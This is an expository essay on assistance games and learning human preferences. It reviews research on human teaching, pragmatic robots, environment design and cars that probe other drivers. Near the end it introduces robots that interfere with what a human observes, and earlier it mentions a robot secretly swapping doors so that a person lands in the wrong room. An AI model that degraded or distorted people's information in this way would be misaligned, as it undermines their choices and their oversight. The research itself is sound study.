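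The robot mistakes her for someone who slightly prefers sandwiches but often chooses wrongly. The apparent noise in her choices doesn't behave like ordinary noise. If the sandwich were better by 0.2 on both speed and health, the weighted difference would be 0.2, the same as its average in the first case, yet she would choose the sandwich every time. A robot that uses a single β for both decisions must get at least one of them wrong. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers who train language models on human preferences usually make people choose between two answers, without the option of calling them incomparable.

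A defender of assistance games can drop the assumption of a complete ranking and keep the rest. Benavoli and colleagues let the person keep both options when neither is better in every respect, and have the robot learn several utility functions. In a simulation with two hidden utilities, their method recovered both from 100 choices, up to changes of scale that preserve the order of the options. If she rejects an option, the robot can infer that another was better on both utilities. If she keeps two, it can infer that choosing between them involves a trade-off, which is different from a difference too small for her to notice. If the sandwich were slightly quicker to make, that would settle a near tie but not a real conflict between speed and health.

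Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this only postpones the problem. Assuming that human values form a utility function is already a normative commitment, and Spizzirri thinks the assumption is false. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover. A robot can represent several objectives without weighing them, but to act, it must use implicit weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask the human every time. Asking becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows.

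Berlin's view is influential but disputed, and it is more persuasive about liberty and equality than about soup and sandwiches. The defender can also accept some of Spizzirri's alternatives. An arbitrary choice does her no wrong if neither dinner is better for her, and the robot can leave the decision to her when the stakes are high. Whether leaving it to her is practical depends on how often important conflicts arise. A kitchen robot may rarely face one, but Spizzirri's example, a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, would face them constantly.

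The objection is harder to answer if people have no fixed preferences at all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. If a preference only forms when someone asks, there was no θ for the robot to infer beforehand. The defender can limit the model to settled preferences, let θ change over time, or model the person as a learner, as Chan and colleagues do. None of these is enough if the robot's actions affect what the person comes to want. Suppose she would grow to love either desk layout after using it for a month. The designer must then decide whether the robot should serve her present preferences or one of the two sets she could have later, and he can't infer the answer from her behaviour.

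## Partners who act in order to be understood

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her has a reason to change what she does. The simulated people in the bandit game informed their robot by accident, while looking for a good arm. In an assistance game, the human already knows what she wants and shares the robot's reward, so she benefits whenever her action makes the robot more useful. She can therefore earn more reward overall by doing her own part of the task slightly worse, if that helps the robot learn what she wants.

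### A small loss in the paperclips game

In the office-supplies game with θ = 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. The robot then makes 90 more staples, which are worth 4.1 less than the 50 of each it would have made if she had made one of each. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own move but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

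To find her best action for every θ, add up what the two players make:

- Two staples lead to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ).
- One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51.
- Two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.

Making two staples is as good as making one paperclip and one staple when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for two paperclips gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. In the optimal equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between these two values. An expert demonstrator does so only when θ is exactly 0.5, so expert demonstration isn't always the best response to a robot that expects it.

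The robot has no reason to change its own policy. If the human makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of 0.22, and making 90 staples is still its best reply. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is in the middle range, with a mean of 0.5, and making 50 of each is still best. A literal robot, which reads every action as an expert demonstration, would make the same choices with a worse belief. After seeing one of each, it would be certain that θ is exactly 0.5.

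Teaching matters only for the 11 percent of θ values in the middle range, so the average gain is small. With a uniform prior, the pair earns an average of 69.0 if the human gives expert demonstrations and 69.3 in the equilibrium. She can also teach too much. Under the rule with cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3, used earlier to illustrate the robot's belief, the pair averages only 68.1. A human with θ = 0.35 would make one paperclip and one staple, for a total of 51, when making two staples would have led to 59.8.

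### Demonstrating a route

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a navigation task with a simulated human. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game while the robot learns. The robot then starts again from a random cell and moves on its own. Each cell's reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point, and θ contains the weights.

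An expert demonstrator goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. An instructive demonstrator picks the route τ that maximizes

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along her route, and φ_θ is the total that the robot would expect on average from someone with her preferences. The number η sets how much reward she will give up to bring the two closer together. This works because the robot uses a form of IRL that infers the weights from feature totals. In the paper's illustration, with two areas of high reward, the instructive demonstrator visits both.

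The researchers drew 500 random values of θ and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. They measured the robot's regret, the distance between the learned and true rewards, and the difference between the routes those two rewards predicted. Instructive demonstrations did significantly better on all three measures, with both 3 and 10 features.

The measures agreed poorly. Cronbach's α, a statistic that approaches 1 when several measures rise and fall together, was only 0.47, so the researchers analysed each measure separately. The two-rooms example suggests a reason for the disagreement. In that example, a reward function could be numerically far from the truth without leaving the human worse off, which is why regret is the more reliable measure for a robot that has to act.

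Regret was lowest when the robot expected some noise in the demonstrations. This expectation gives a teacher more ways to signal her θ. The simulated human was unusually well placed to teach because she knew how the robot learned.

### How people teach

People also change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented at a conference in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some participants to do a task and others to show it to a partner. In one experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Entering the goal was enough to identify it, but people showing the task still preferred paths that pointed to the goal early. On the two goals where the path could make a difference, they chose such a path in an average of 1.8 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task.

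The other experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants who did the task took the efficient route. Those who showed it went out of their way to visit several safe colours, and often stepped back and forth between them. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who only did the task. The two groups earned about the same number of points despite the detours.

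Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching. It still learned the tile values better from the showing routes. So a human can help a robot by teaching, even when the robot's algorithm doesn't account for it. But in some cases she can't teach such a robot at all.

### The literal robot's ceiling

Recall the human and robot who are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place. The *side shape* needs both blocks at the side, and the *mixed shape* needs one at the side and one on top. If b is the literal robot's prior belief in the side shape, the earlier formula says that its belief after the human places a block at the side can rise to at most

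2b / (1 + b)

however rational it assumes she is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. A prior of 0.2 rises only to 0.4/1.2 = 0.33, so a human who wants the side shape gets the mixed one whatever she does.

In *One Step to Alignment*, an undergraduate thesis that preceded the paper, Lazarski (2026) attributes the ceiling to the assumption that the human acts in isolation while the robot only watches. A *pragmatic robot* drops that assumption and considers that the human may be choosing her actions to inform it.

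### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build their pragmatic robot from a chain of imagined players. In the numbers below, the prior on the side shape is 0.2, each block that fits the human's shape earns 1, and each block that doesn't loses 1.

1. **The expert human** acts as if she were alone. For the side shape she places a block at the side. For the mixed shape she picks the side or the top at random.
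2. **The literal robot** assumes that it is watching the expert human. After a block at the side, its belief in the side shape is 0.33. It then expects 0.67 from placing its own block at the side and 1.33 from placing it on top. It is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so it chooses the side 34 percent of the time. After a block on top, it is certain that she wants the mixed shape, and chooses the side 88 percent of the time.
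3. **The teaching human** predicts how the literal robot will respond and chooses accordingly. The table shows what she expects the two blocks to earn.

| She wants | She places her block at the side | She places it on top |
|---|---|---|
| Side shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Mixed shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

4. **The pragmatic robot** assumes that it is watching the teaching human. She places her block at the side if she wants the side shape and on top if she wants the mixed one, so the robot can tell which shape she wants.

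If the teaching human never makes mistakes, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the side shape from 0.2 to 1. If she is Boltzmann-rational, it rises to 0.71 at β = 5 and 0.95 at β = 10. The literal robot's belief can never rise above 0.33.

This chain of reasoning depends on the mistakes of the imagined literal robot. If that robot always chose its better option, it would complete the mixed shape whatever the human did, and she would have no reason to prefer either placement. If its β were 10 instead of 1, a human who wants the mixed shape would gain only 0.0025 by starting on top. Her own β would have to be about 1,700 before the pragmatic robot could be 95 percent sure of the side shape. No real person is that sensitive to her chances. People might still use the same code because placing a block at the side seems a natural way to ask for the side shape.

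Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning is enough if two conditions hold. Different goals must lead the teaching human to different actions, and signalling must not lower the pair's reward below what they would get if the robot knew the goal. Both conditions hold here, since the pragmatic robot and the teaching human get both blocks right for either shape. They earn as much as they would if the robot knew her goal, so further levels of reasoning could not increase their reward.

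The algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks these conditions. For each human action, it computes the literal robot's belief and noisy response. It then finds the best actions for each goal, and stops if two goals share a best action or if signaling a goal would reduce the reward. Otherwise it returns a dictionary that the robot can use to look up which goal each action signals. The running time grows only with the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

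These conditions are restrictive. Every goal needs its own action, so a cook with four possible actions can signal at most four recipes. The paperclips game meets neither condition, because the human has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and the useful signal at θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of reward. Most household tasks probably fall under the case where one action fits several goals, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work. They tested the algorithm only on the two shapes, with no human participants.

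### Planning over several steps

In longer tasks, the human can spread her signals over time and respond to what the robot does. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) computed equilibria for one such task, in which a human and robot chop, slice, purée and toast ingredients in a kitchen. The human is Boltzmann-rational and isn't trying to teach as such, but the value she assigns to an action takes into account how it will change the robot's belief and what the robot will do as a result. This makes the problem circular, since the robot's interpretation of an action depends on the action's value to her, which depends on the robot's interpretation. Fisac and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the task, looking for a self-consistent interpretation at each step.

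In one example, a human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions makes the wrong dish.

With four recipes, the pairs succeeded this often:

| Human's β | Expert human and literal robot | Teaching human and pragmatic robot |
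|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both the human and the robot differ between the two columns, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation. The robot also had the right model of the human in every case.

The algorithm of Malik and colleagues, which the first section mentioned, computes such equilibria more cheaply because it avoids the standard method's search through every rule linking preferences to human actions. It has four steps:

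1. Fix a plan σ for the robot. It consists of a first action aᴿ and, for each action aᴴ the human might take, a plan v(aᴴ) to follow afterwards.
2. Work backwards from the end of the task, so that the value α of each later plan is already available for every pair of world state and θ.
3. For each such pair, s, compute what each human action would be worth to her:

   Q(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α(s′; v(aᴴ))

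   where the sum is over the possible next states s′.
4. Assume that she picks the action with the highest Q, so that the robot's plan is worth

   α(s; σ) = R(s) + γ · max Q(s, aᴴ, σ)

The maximum in step 4 replaces the standard Bellman update, and the paper proves that the resulting policy is still optimal. If the human makes mistakes, the designer replaces the maximum with an average of the Q-values, weighted by how likely the human is to choose each action.

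With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the problem in 0.31 seconds even with six. Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

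The method requires a human who sees the whole state, including θ, and knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions. Her choices must depend only on the resulting Q-values. This allows her to make many kinds of mistakes, but not to mispredict what the robot will do next.

The solutions include some surprising signals. In the sandwich-or-soup kitchen, the robot starts by preparing meat. The human then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were working alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup. The robot would infer the same thing if she were only pausing to think.

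### When the robot wrongly assumes teaching

A robot can mistake a human partner's teaching for ordinary behaviour, or her ordinary behaviour for teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. Their example is a robot that watches a person walk and infers whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who ignores the robot is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is ignoring it, raises its belief that grass is forbidden to two thirds. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and it is wrong if grass is allowed and she just happened to take the pavement.

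Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Let H₀ be a human who ignores the robot and R₀ the literal robot, which is the best response to her. Let H₁ be a teaching human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and let R₁ be the pragmatic robot, the best response to H₁. If U is the payoff, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

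The proof takes three steps:

- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so replacing it with R₀ can't help.
- H₁ was chosen to do at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, so replacing H₁ with H₀ can't help either.
- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so replacing it with R₁ can't help.

A literal robot paired with a human who is teaching it never does worse than a pragmatic robot paired with one who ignores it. Milli and Dragan therefore conclude that the literal assumption is safer.

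This conclusion goes further than the proof, because the two mismatched pairs contain different humans. A designer chooses only the robot. The block-building game shows the difference. Suppose the robot's prior is accurate, so that people want the side shape 20 percent of the time. The chances of building the right shape are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching human | 0.8 | 1.0 |
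| Human who ignores the robot | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The pragmatic robot does badly with a human who ignores it. When she wants the mixed shape, she starts at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the side shape. The table is consistent with the theorem, but choosing the wrong robot reduces the reward by 0.2 in either row, so the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of people teach.

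Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on the coloured-tile routes that Ho and colleagues had collected, and counted how often each robot's best guess among the eight reward functions was right. The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, which is the order the theorem predicts. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when both learned from people who were teaching, though this difference wasn't significant. With simulated teachers who behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed, it did better, so real teachers must differ from the model in ways that reduce the robot's accuracy.

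One difference between people and the teaching model is that some people don't seem to teach. The model described only 70 percent of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, but it was still more accurate than the literal robot, whose accuracy hardly changed. The mixture therefore explains only part of the result, and they attribute the rest to other, unknown differences between people and the model.

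They also tried giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of the human, in which each action is a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour. That model predicted people's routes much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward didn't improve. Bayes' rule, P(a | θ) · P(θ) = P(a) · P(θ | a), shows how this can happen. A model can get better at predicting an action a, given the reward θ, just by learning which actions are common overall. If people often step back and forth whatever the colours mean, a model that includes this habit will predict their actions better without helping the robot infer what the colours mean.

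Milli and Dragan use a small example to prove that a model can be better at predicting people's behaviour but worse at inferring their reward functions. The example contains nine demonstrations, six of them from people with the second of two reward functions, while the robot's prior gives the two functions even odds. One model matches the observed frequencies exactly. The other gets the second group's behaviour wrong, yet gives the true reward functions a higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.125, because its error compensates for the misleading prior. If the prior matched the data, the accurate model would assign the higher probability, 0.148 against 0.128. A designer who sees a better predictor do worse at inference should therefore also check the prior.

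Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that accuracy isn't all that matters. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, which gives her more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of her is wrong. The block-building game supports this when the robot's prior is misleading. Suppose the robot gives the side shape a probability of 0.2, but people want it half the time. With humans who ignore the robot, the literal robot now succeeds 50 percent of the time and the pragmatic robot 75 percent. The pragmatic robot succeeds more often whenever people want the side shape more than a third of the time.

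I find the reply convincing only where a person can see what the robot is doing and learn to correct it. It doesn't apply to the coloured tiles, where each person gave a demonstration and never saw what the learner inferred from it. Only the accuracy of the inference matters there, and the pragmatic robot had no advantage.

Malik and colleagues varied the human and robot separately in simulations with four recipes. This table shows how often the pair made the right dish when the robot knew whether the human was rational or noisy, but could be wrong about whether she was teaching:

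| Simulated human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching, rational | 100% | 100% |
| Teaching, Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 97% |
| Ignores the robot, rational | 70% | 74% |
| Ignores the robot, Boltzmann-rational | 48% | 41% |

Whether the human taught mattered more than how the robot interpreted her. The pragmatic robot lost 7 points with a noisy human who ignored it and gained 22 with a noisy human who taught. (Its small lead in the third row is probably chance, since a literal robot is the best response to that human.)

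They also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with a virtual robot of each kind. The pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful overall. The robots did about equally well with two to four recipes, but the pragmatic robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot. The researchers had told all the participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching, which may have influenced both their behaviour and their ratings. Many participants nevertheless described acting much the same way with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

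### Sharing a code

Teaching works only if both players give the actions the same meaning, as in the lava game from the first section. Fisac and colleagues give a similar example, where a human presses a red or blue button to make a robot fetch a red or blue object. Matching the button's color to the object's is an equilibrium, and so is the opposite code, though matching seems more obvious.

People often solve coordination problems by settling on whatever stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two people who have to meet but haven't agreed on a time might both choose noon. In the work of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the focal point is what the expert human would do alone. Both players start from that behavior, and the signals develop from there.

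The task can also make one code better than another. In the block-building game, if the players swapped the signals so that a block on top meant the side shape, that block would be in the wrong place and the pair could no longer complete the shape correctly. Pressing a button does not advance the task, so either button code works equally well. A designer can therefore expect more agreement about signals that are also useful steps in the task. The pause that means "sandwich" is riskier, since few people would guess its meaning.

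Players who don't share a code at the start may be able to develop one by playing repeatedly, as in the games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. Otherwise the designer can give the robot a code that people are likely to guess, or train the people.

### Training the teacher

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them assume good teaching. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) worked on the human side of that problem in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*. They studied robots that learn to copy movements rather than infer rewards, but the same gap between doing a task and teaching it appears. In simulation, every demonstration completed the task, yet a robot trained on consistent grasping movements succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for one trained on movements with varying paths.

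The researchers then recruited 20 novices and gave half of them augmented-reality cues while they practised, showing where to move, how to hold the object and how fast to go. The others practised the same number of times without cues. Afterwards, everyone gave new demonstrations without cues. For the object they had practised with, the success rate of robots taught by the group that had cues rose from 14 to 75 percent, while the rate for the group that didn't went from 17 to 15 percent.

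Two months later, without further training, the trained group still taught better. On five kinds of fruit that neither group had practised with, the trained group's robots succeeded 85 percent of the time, against 46 percent for the control group's. Sun and colleagues used one type of robot and one learning method, so the skill may not transfer to other robots or methods.

Teaching robots that copy movements may take a different skill from the one that helped in the coloured-tile experiment. There, good teachers made detours and visited a variety of tiles, because the learner had to work out which colours were safe. The robots that copied movements learned best from demonstrations that were all alike. A person therefore needs to know something about how her robot learns before she can teach it well.

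## Arranging situations in which the partner's choice is informative

A robot that controls part of its human partner's surroundings doesn't have to depend on her being a skilled teacher. The *induced environment* is the decision problem she faces once the robot has settled on a policy. By changing its policy, the robot changes that problem and therefore what her choices can reveal.

The person in the hall with two buttons may like pressing the left one or may like being in room X. Suppose the robot controls the doors and starts with even odds on the two explanations. If she always chooses the best option, both explanations predict the left button with the usual doors, so her choice carries 0 bits of information about which one is true. After the robot swaps the doors, they predict different buttons and her choice carries 1 bit, which is enough to identify the true explanation. If she is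 instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, each press after the swap carries only 0.16 bits, because 27 percent of her presses point to the wrong explanation.

The swap does her no harm as long as she knows about it. If the robot swaps the doors secretly, she presses left whichever of the two reasons she has, so the robot learns nothing, and if she likes X, she ends up in Y.

### What each response rules out

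Kleine Büning and colleagues study a game in which the human always knows what the robot will do. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy and shows it to her. She chooses her own policy in response, and both play until the episode ends. (Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.) If the robot takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the human faces the transition rule

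P_π(s′ | s, b) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

where b is her action and the sum is over the robot's actions. This is an ordinary MDP. If she responds optimally, the linear inequalities of Ng and Russell describe every reward function that fits her response. A new robot policy leads to new inequalities, and the feasible set shrinks to the rewards that satisfy all of them.

How far it can shrink depends on the robot's influence. A robot whose actions never affect the transitions faces an ordinary IRL problem. If the human's actions never affect the transitions, her behaviour contains no information about the reward.

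Kleine Büning and colleagues consider a robot that can induce any transition rule, a human who responds optimally, and a reward that depends only on the state. They prove that some robot policy then has an optimal human response that fits only the positive affine transformations of the true reward. These transformations multiply the true reward by a non-negative number and add a constant.

The proof builds an environment out of carefully balanced gambles, and a case with three rooms shows how it works. She values X at 1, Y at 0.5 and Z at 0. Every room has two buttons, and the first always sends her to a random room with equal chances. The robot sets up the second button differently in each room:

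| Room she is in | Where the second button leads | What the robot learns if she presses the first |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y with probability 2/3, X or Z with 1/6 each | R(X) + R(Z) ≥ 2R(Y) |
| Y | X or Z with 1/2 each | 2R(Y) ≥ R(X) + R(Z) |
| Z | Z with probability 2/3, Y with 1/3 | R(X) ≥ R(Z) |

If she presses the first button in all three rooms, the first two inequalities together imply that Y is exactly halfway between X and Z, and the third rules out the reversed order. Only the scale and the constant remain unknown.

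This inference works only if she presses the first button in both rooms X and Y, even though she is indifferent between the buttons there. If she pressed the second button in X, the robot would learn only that Y is worth at least the midpoint. The designer of these gambles also had to know that Y was halfway, so the robot can't use the construction to discover an unknown reward in one step. It can, however, check a guess by building the ideal environment for the guessed reward and seeing whether her response rules out every reward except transformations of that guess.

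Unlimited influence is also a very strong condition, because the robot would need to control the exact probability of each next state for every state and human action. For example, a robot that unlocks doors can't make a person in the kitchen move to the attic with probability 1/6.

The robot needs to know much less than this to help well. Many rewards outside the affine family still lead to the same best joint policy, so the robot can treat them as equivalent. If it will only ever choose between X and Z for her, the third inequality is enough.

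### Acting on a guess and watching the response

Kleine Büning and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for a robot that sees the human's whole policy after each episode:

1. Commit to a policy, which can be arbitrary in the first episode.
2. Observe the human's response and add its inequalities to the earlier ones.
3. Draw a random direction, and use linear programming to find the feasible reward that lies farthest in that direction. Draw again if the result is a constant reward.
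4. Compute the best joint policy for that reward, and commit to the robot's half of it in the next episode.

The robot acts as though its current guess about the reward were true, without deliberately testing it. If the guess leads to a good joint policy, the pair loses nothing in that episode, even if the guess is wrong. If it leads to a bad policy, the human's response may contradict the guess, and the robot then discards it along with every other reward that predicts the same best responses. There are only finitely many such groups of rewards, so the average regret goes to zero.

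The guarantee assumes that whenever a wrong guess leads to a bad joint policy, at least one of her optimal responses contradicts the guess. It also assumes that she breaks ties at random, so that this response eventually occurs. The first assumption fails if the robot opens exactly one room each day and she has no choice but to enter it. If the robot wrongly guesses that she prefers Y, it opens Y and she goes in. Her behaviour fits the guess, so the robot can go on opening the wrong room indefinitely unless it gives her a choice.

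They tested the approach in a game called Maze-Maker. The human and the robot share a cart on a 7 × 7 grid in which the doors between cells are locked. At each step the robot unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the human tries to move it through one. A move succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise takes the cart to a random neighbouring cell. Three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, lie in cells that only the human knows, and each disappears when the cart reaches it. The robot's policy amounts to a maze, which the human sees before starting.

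With simulated humans who responded optimally, the algorithm's regret per episode fell well below that of standard IRL within a few episodes, though standard IRL had seen only the human's response to the first, random maze. A second, fairer experiment used a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 10. The robot didn't know β and saw only the human's path, which averaged about ten steps. One robot kept collecting paths from the first maze, while the other changed the maze as its belief changed. More paths from the first maze improved the robot's estimate, but paths from new mazes improved it much more. The second robot did better even though its regret was calculated from the policies it played while learning. The same pattern appeared in randomly generated environments with 200 states.

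### Choosing the most useful environment

A robot that can pick the environment freely might look for the one where it expects to learn most. But some information is useless to it. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose the environment in which the robot's current belief would serve it worst. For each environment T, they find the policy with the smallest expected loss under the belief, and then pick the T where that loss is largest:

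max over T of min over π of E[loss of π in T]

In the two-rooms example, a robot choosing for her would lose nothing with the usual doors. With the doors swapped, its expected loss would be 0.5 whichever button it chose, so the rule selects the swap. The rule would not favor a change for revealing her taste in wallpaper if wallpaper mattered in none of the available environments. It also tends to avoid impossible tasks, because when no policy can achieve anything, a robot loses nothing compared with the best policy.

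One test of the rule used a maze with three goal squares and strips of lava, where the learner could add or move obstacles. The learner received two demonstrations in each of three mazes. When the rule chose the mazes, the learner located all three goals and all the lava. With one fixed maze, it found only the nearest goal, since a sensible demonstrator never goes to the others. Random obstacles also gave poor results, and some of the random mazes were unsolvable, so the demonstrations in them contained no information.

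The advantage was less consistent in harder tasks with continuous movement. The next table shows how well policies trained on the learned rewards did in new environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the demonstrator's level. Every method used 50 demonstrations.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
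| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

The last three tasks are simulated bodies that learn to move, with changes in gravity and body shape between environments. Choosing environments carefully helped in the continuous maze and Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random variety did about as well. The case for varied environments is therefore stronger than the case for this particular way of choosing them. (In Swimmer, direct imitation scored 130, so learning a reward isn't always worth the trouble.)

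Another approach measures how sharply a person's response depends on the unknown quantity. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses Fisher information for this. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who chooses between two options, the Fisher information about the difference in value is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she picks the first. If she prefers X to Y by 3, she chooses X 95 percent of the time, and each choice provides 0.045 units of information. If the robot adds something to Y that it knows is worth 3 to her, she chooses each half the time, and each choice provides 0.25 units, over five times as much. Her choices are most informative about the strength of her preference when she values the options almost equally, which is also why the three-room construction relied on ties.

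In Chen and colleagues' game, the two players have separate costs, so their interests can conflict. Chen and colleagues prove that the leader's estimate of the follower's costs converges to the truth. The estimate also converges when the leader weighs what it learns against its own costs, and in that case, if the costs are quadratic, the leader's strategy approaches the best commitment. The leader must know the form of the follower's cost function and how rational the follower is, which is seldom possible when the follower is a person.

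### Probing that emerges in training

The methods so far have an explicit rule for learning from responses, but probing can also emerge without one. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of neural networks, a principal and an assistant, to collect objects on a grid. Only the principal's input specified which of two kinds of object to collect. Both networks received a reward of 1 for each correct object and −1 for each wrong one, and they could communicate only by moving.

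In one experiment, each network saw only the cells next to it, and the objects lay around the edge of the grid. The assistant learned to walk alongside the principal until a move revealed the target, and then to collect objects on its own.

Another experiment discouraged the principal from volunteering information. The principal lost 0.1 for each move, and in half the games the assistant already knew the target. When the assistant didn't know, it in effect asked by moving into the principal's view, although nobody had programmed either network to ask questions. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the object was worth collecting.

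Woodward and colleagues also tested assistants with ten people, who saw images of a grid with lemons and plums. People scored 4.2 on average with an assistant and 3.8 alone, while assistants playing with their training partners scored 4.6. People scored lower than the training partners because the assistant inferred the wrong fruit in 12 percent of their games. In the other games, people and assistants did as well as the trained pairs. The assistants sometimes misread people because they had learned to interpret one particular partner. Woodward and colleagues suggest that training each assistant with many partners might help. The study didn't use the question-asking task, so it didn't test whether a person would recognise an assistant's approach as a question.

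### Testing other drivers

Drivers probe each other regularly. Someone who wants to change lanes may edge towards the next lane to see whether the car behind makes room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave an autonomous car a way to plan such moves. The car keeps a belief b about whether the other driver is attentive or distracted, and chooses its actions to maximize

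H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r

H is entropy, the uncertainty in the belief, r is the car's ordinary reward for driving well, and λ sets the balance between the two. The car predicts reactions using a separate reward function for each type of driver, and the distracted driver's function gives less weight to avoiding collisions. If a reaction raises the car's belief that the driver is attentive from 0.5 to 0.9, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the car's reward for learning is 0.53.

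With this objective, the car nudged into the driver's lane, braked in front of the driver, or inched into an intersection. Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car identified both states significantly more accurately than a car that only updated its belief while driving normally. As it learned that a driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed out of the intersection.

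A bonus for information rewards the car equally for a bit that will change how it drives and for one that won't, a weakness that the rule based on expected loss avoids. Sadigh and colleagues set λ by experiment and acknowledge that balancing learning against the task remains a challenge. The other driver also isn't a partner in an assistance game, since the two cars may compete for the same gap in traffic.

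Later work keeps the idea and adds safeguards or a more detailed model of the driver. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports better simulated driving than with passive learning, though it assumes that the human never adapts. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) limits the average severity of the worst outcomes. In its merging example, the car must estimate whether a driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. The probe at first raises the estimated probability of "aggressive", and the driver's change of speed then shifts the estimate towards "neutral" and later "cooperative". *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) also maximizes information about the other driver's preference during lane changes, but takes into account that the car's movements affect what the other driver believes.

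### When the robot can change what the person sees

In the examples so far, the robot changed the world and the human could see the change. A robot can sometimes change only what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues study *partially observable assistance games*, in which each player receives private observations of the world. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have affected the world and the immediate reward in the same way but given the human a strictly more informative signal. A signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it by scrambling the other without knowing the true state.

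In their main example of learning preferences, a woman wants to run a job on a computer cluster and has to choose between two machines, or nodes. She cares a lot about whether a node is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about whether its CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference, and later it will have to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. Getting the first choice right is worth 1, and getting the later one right is worth 10.

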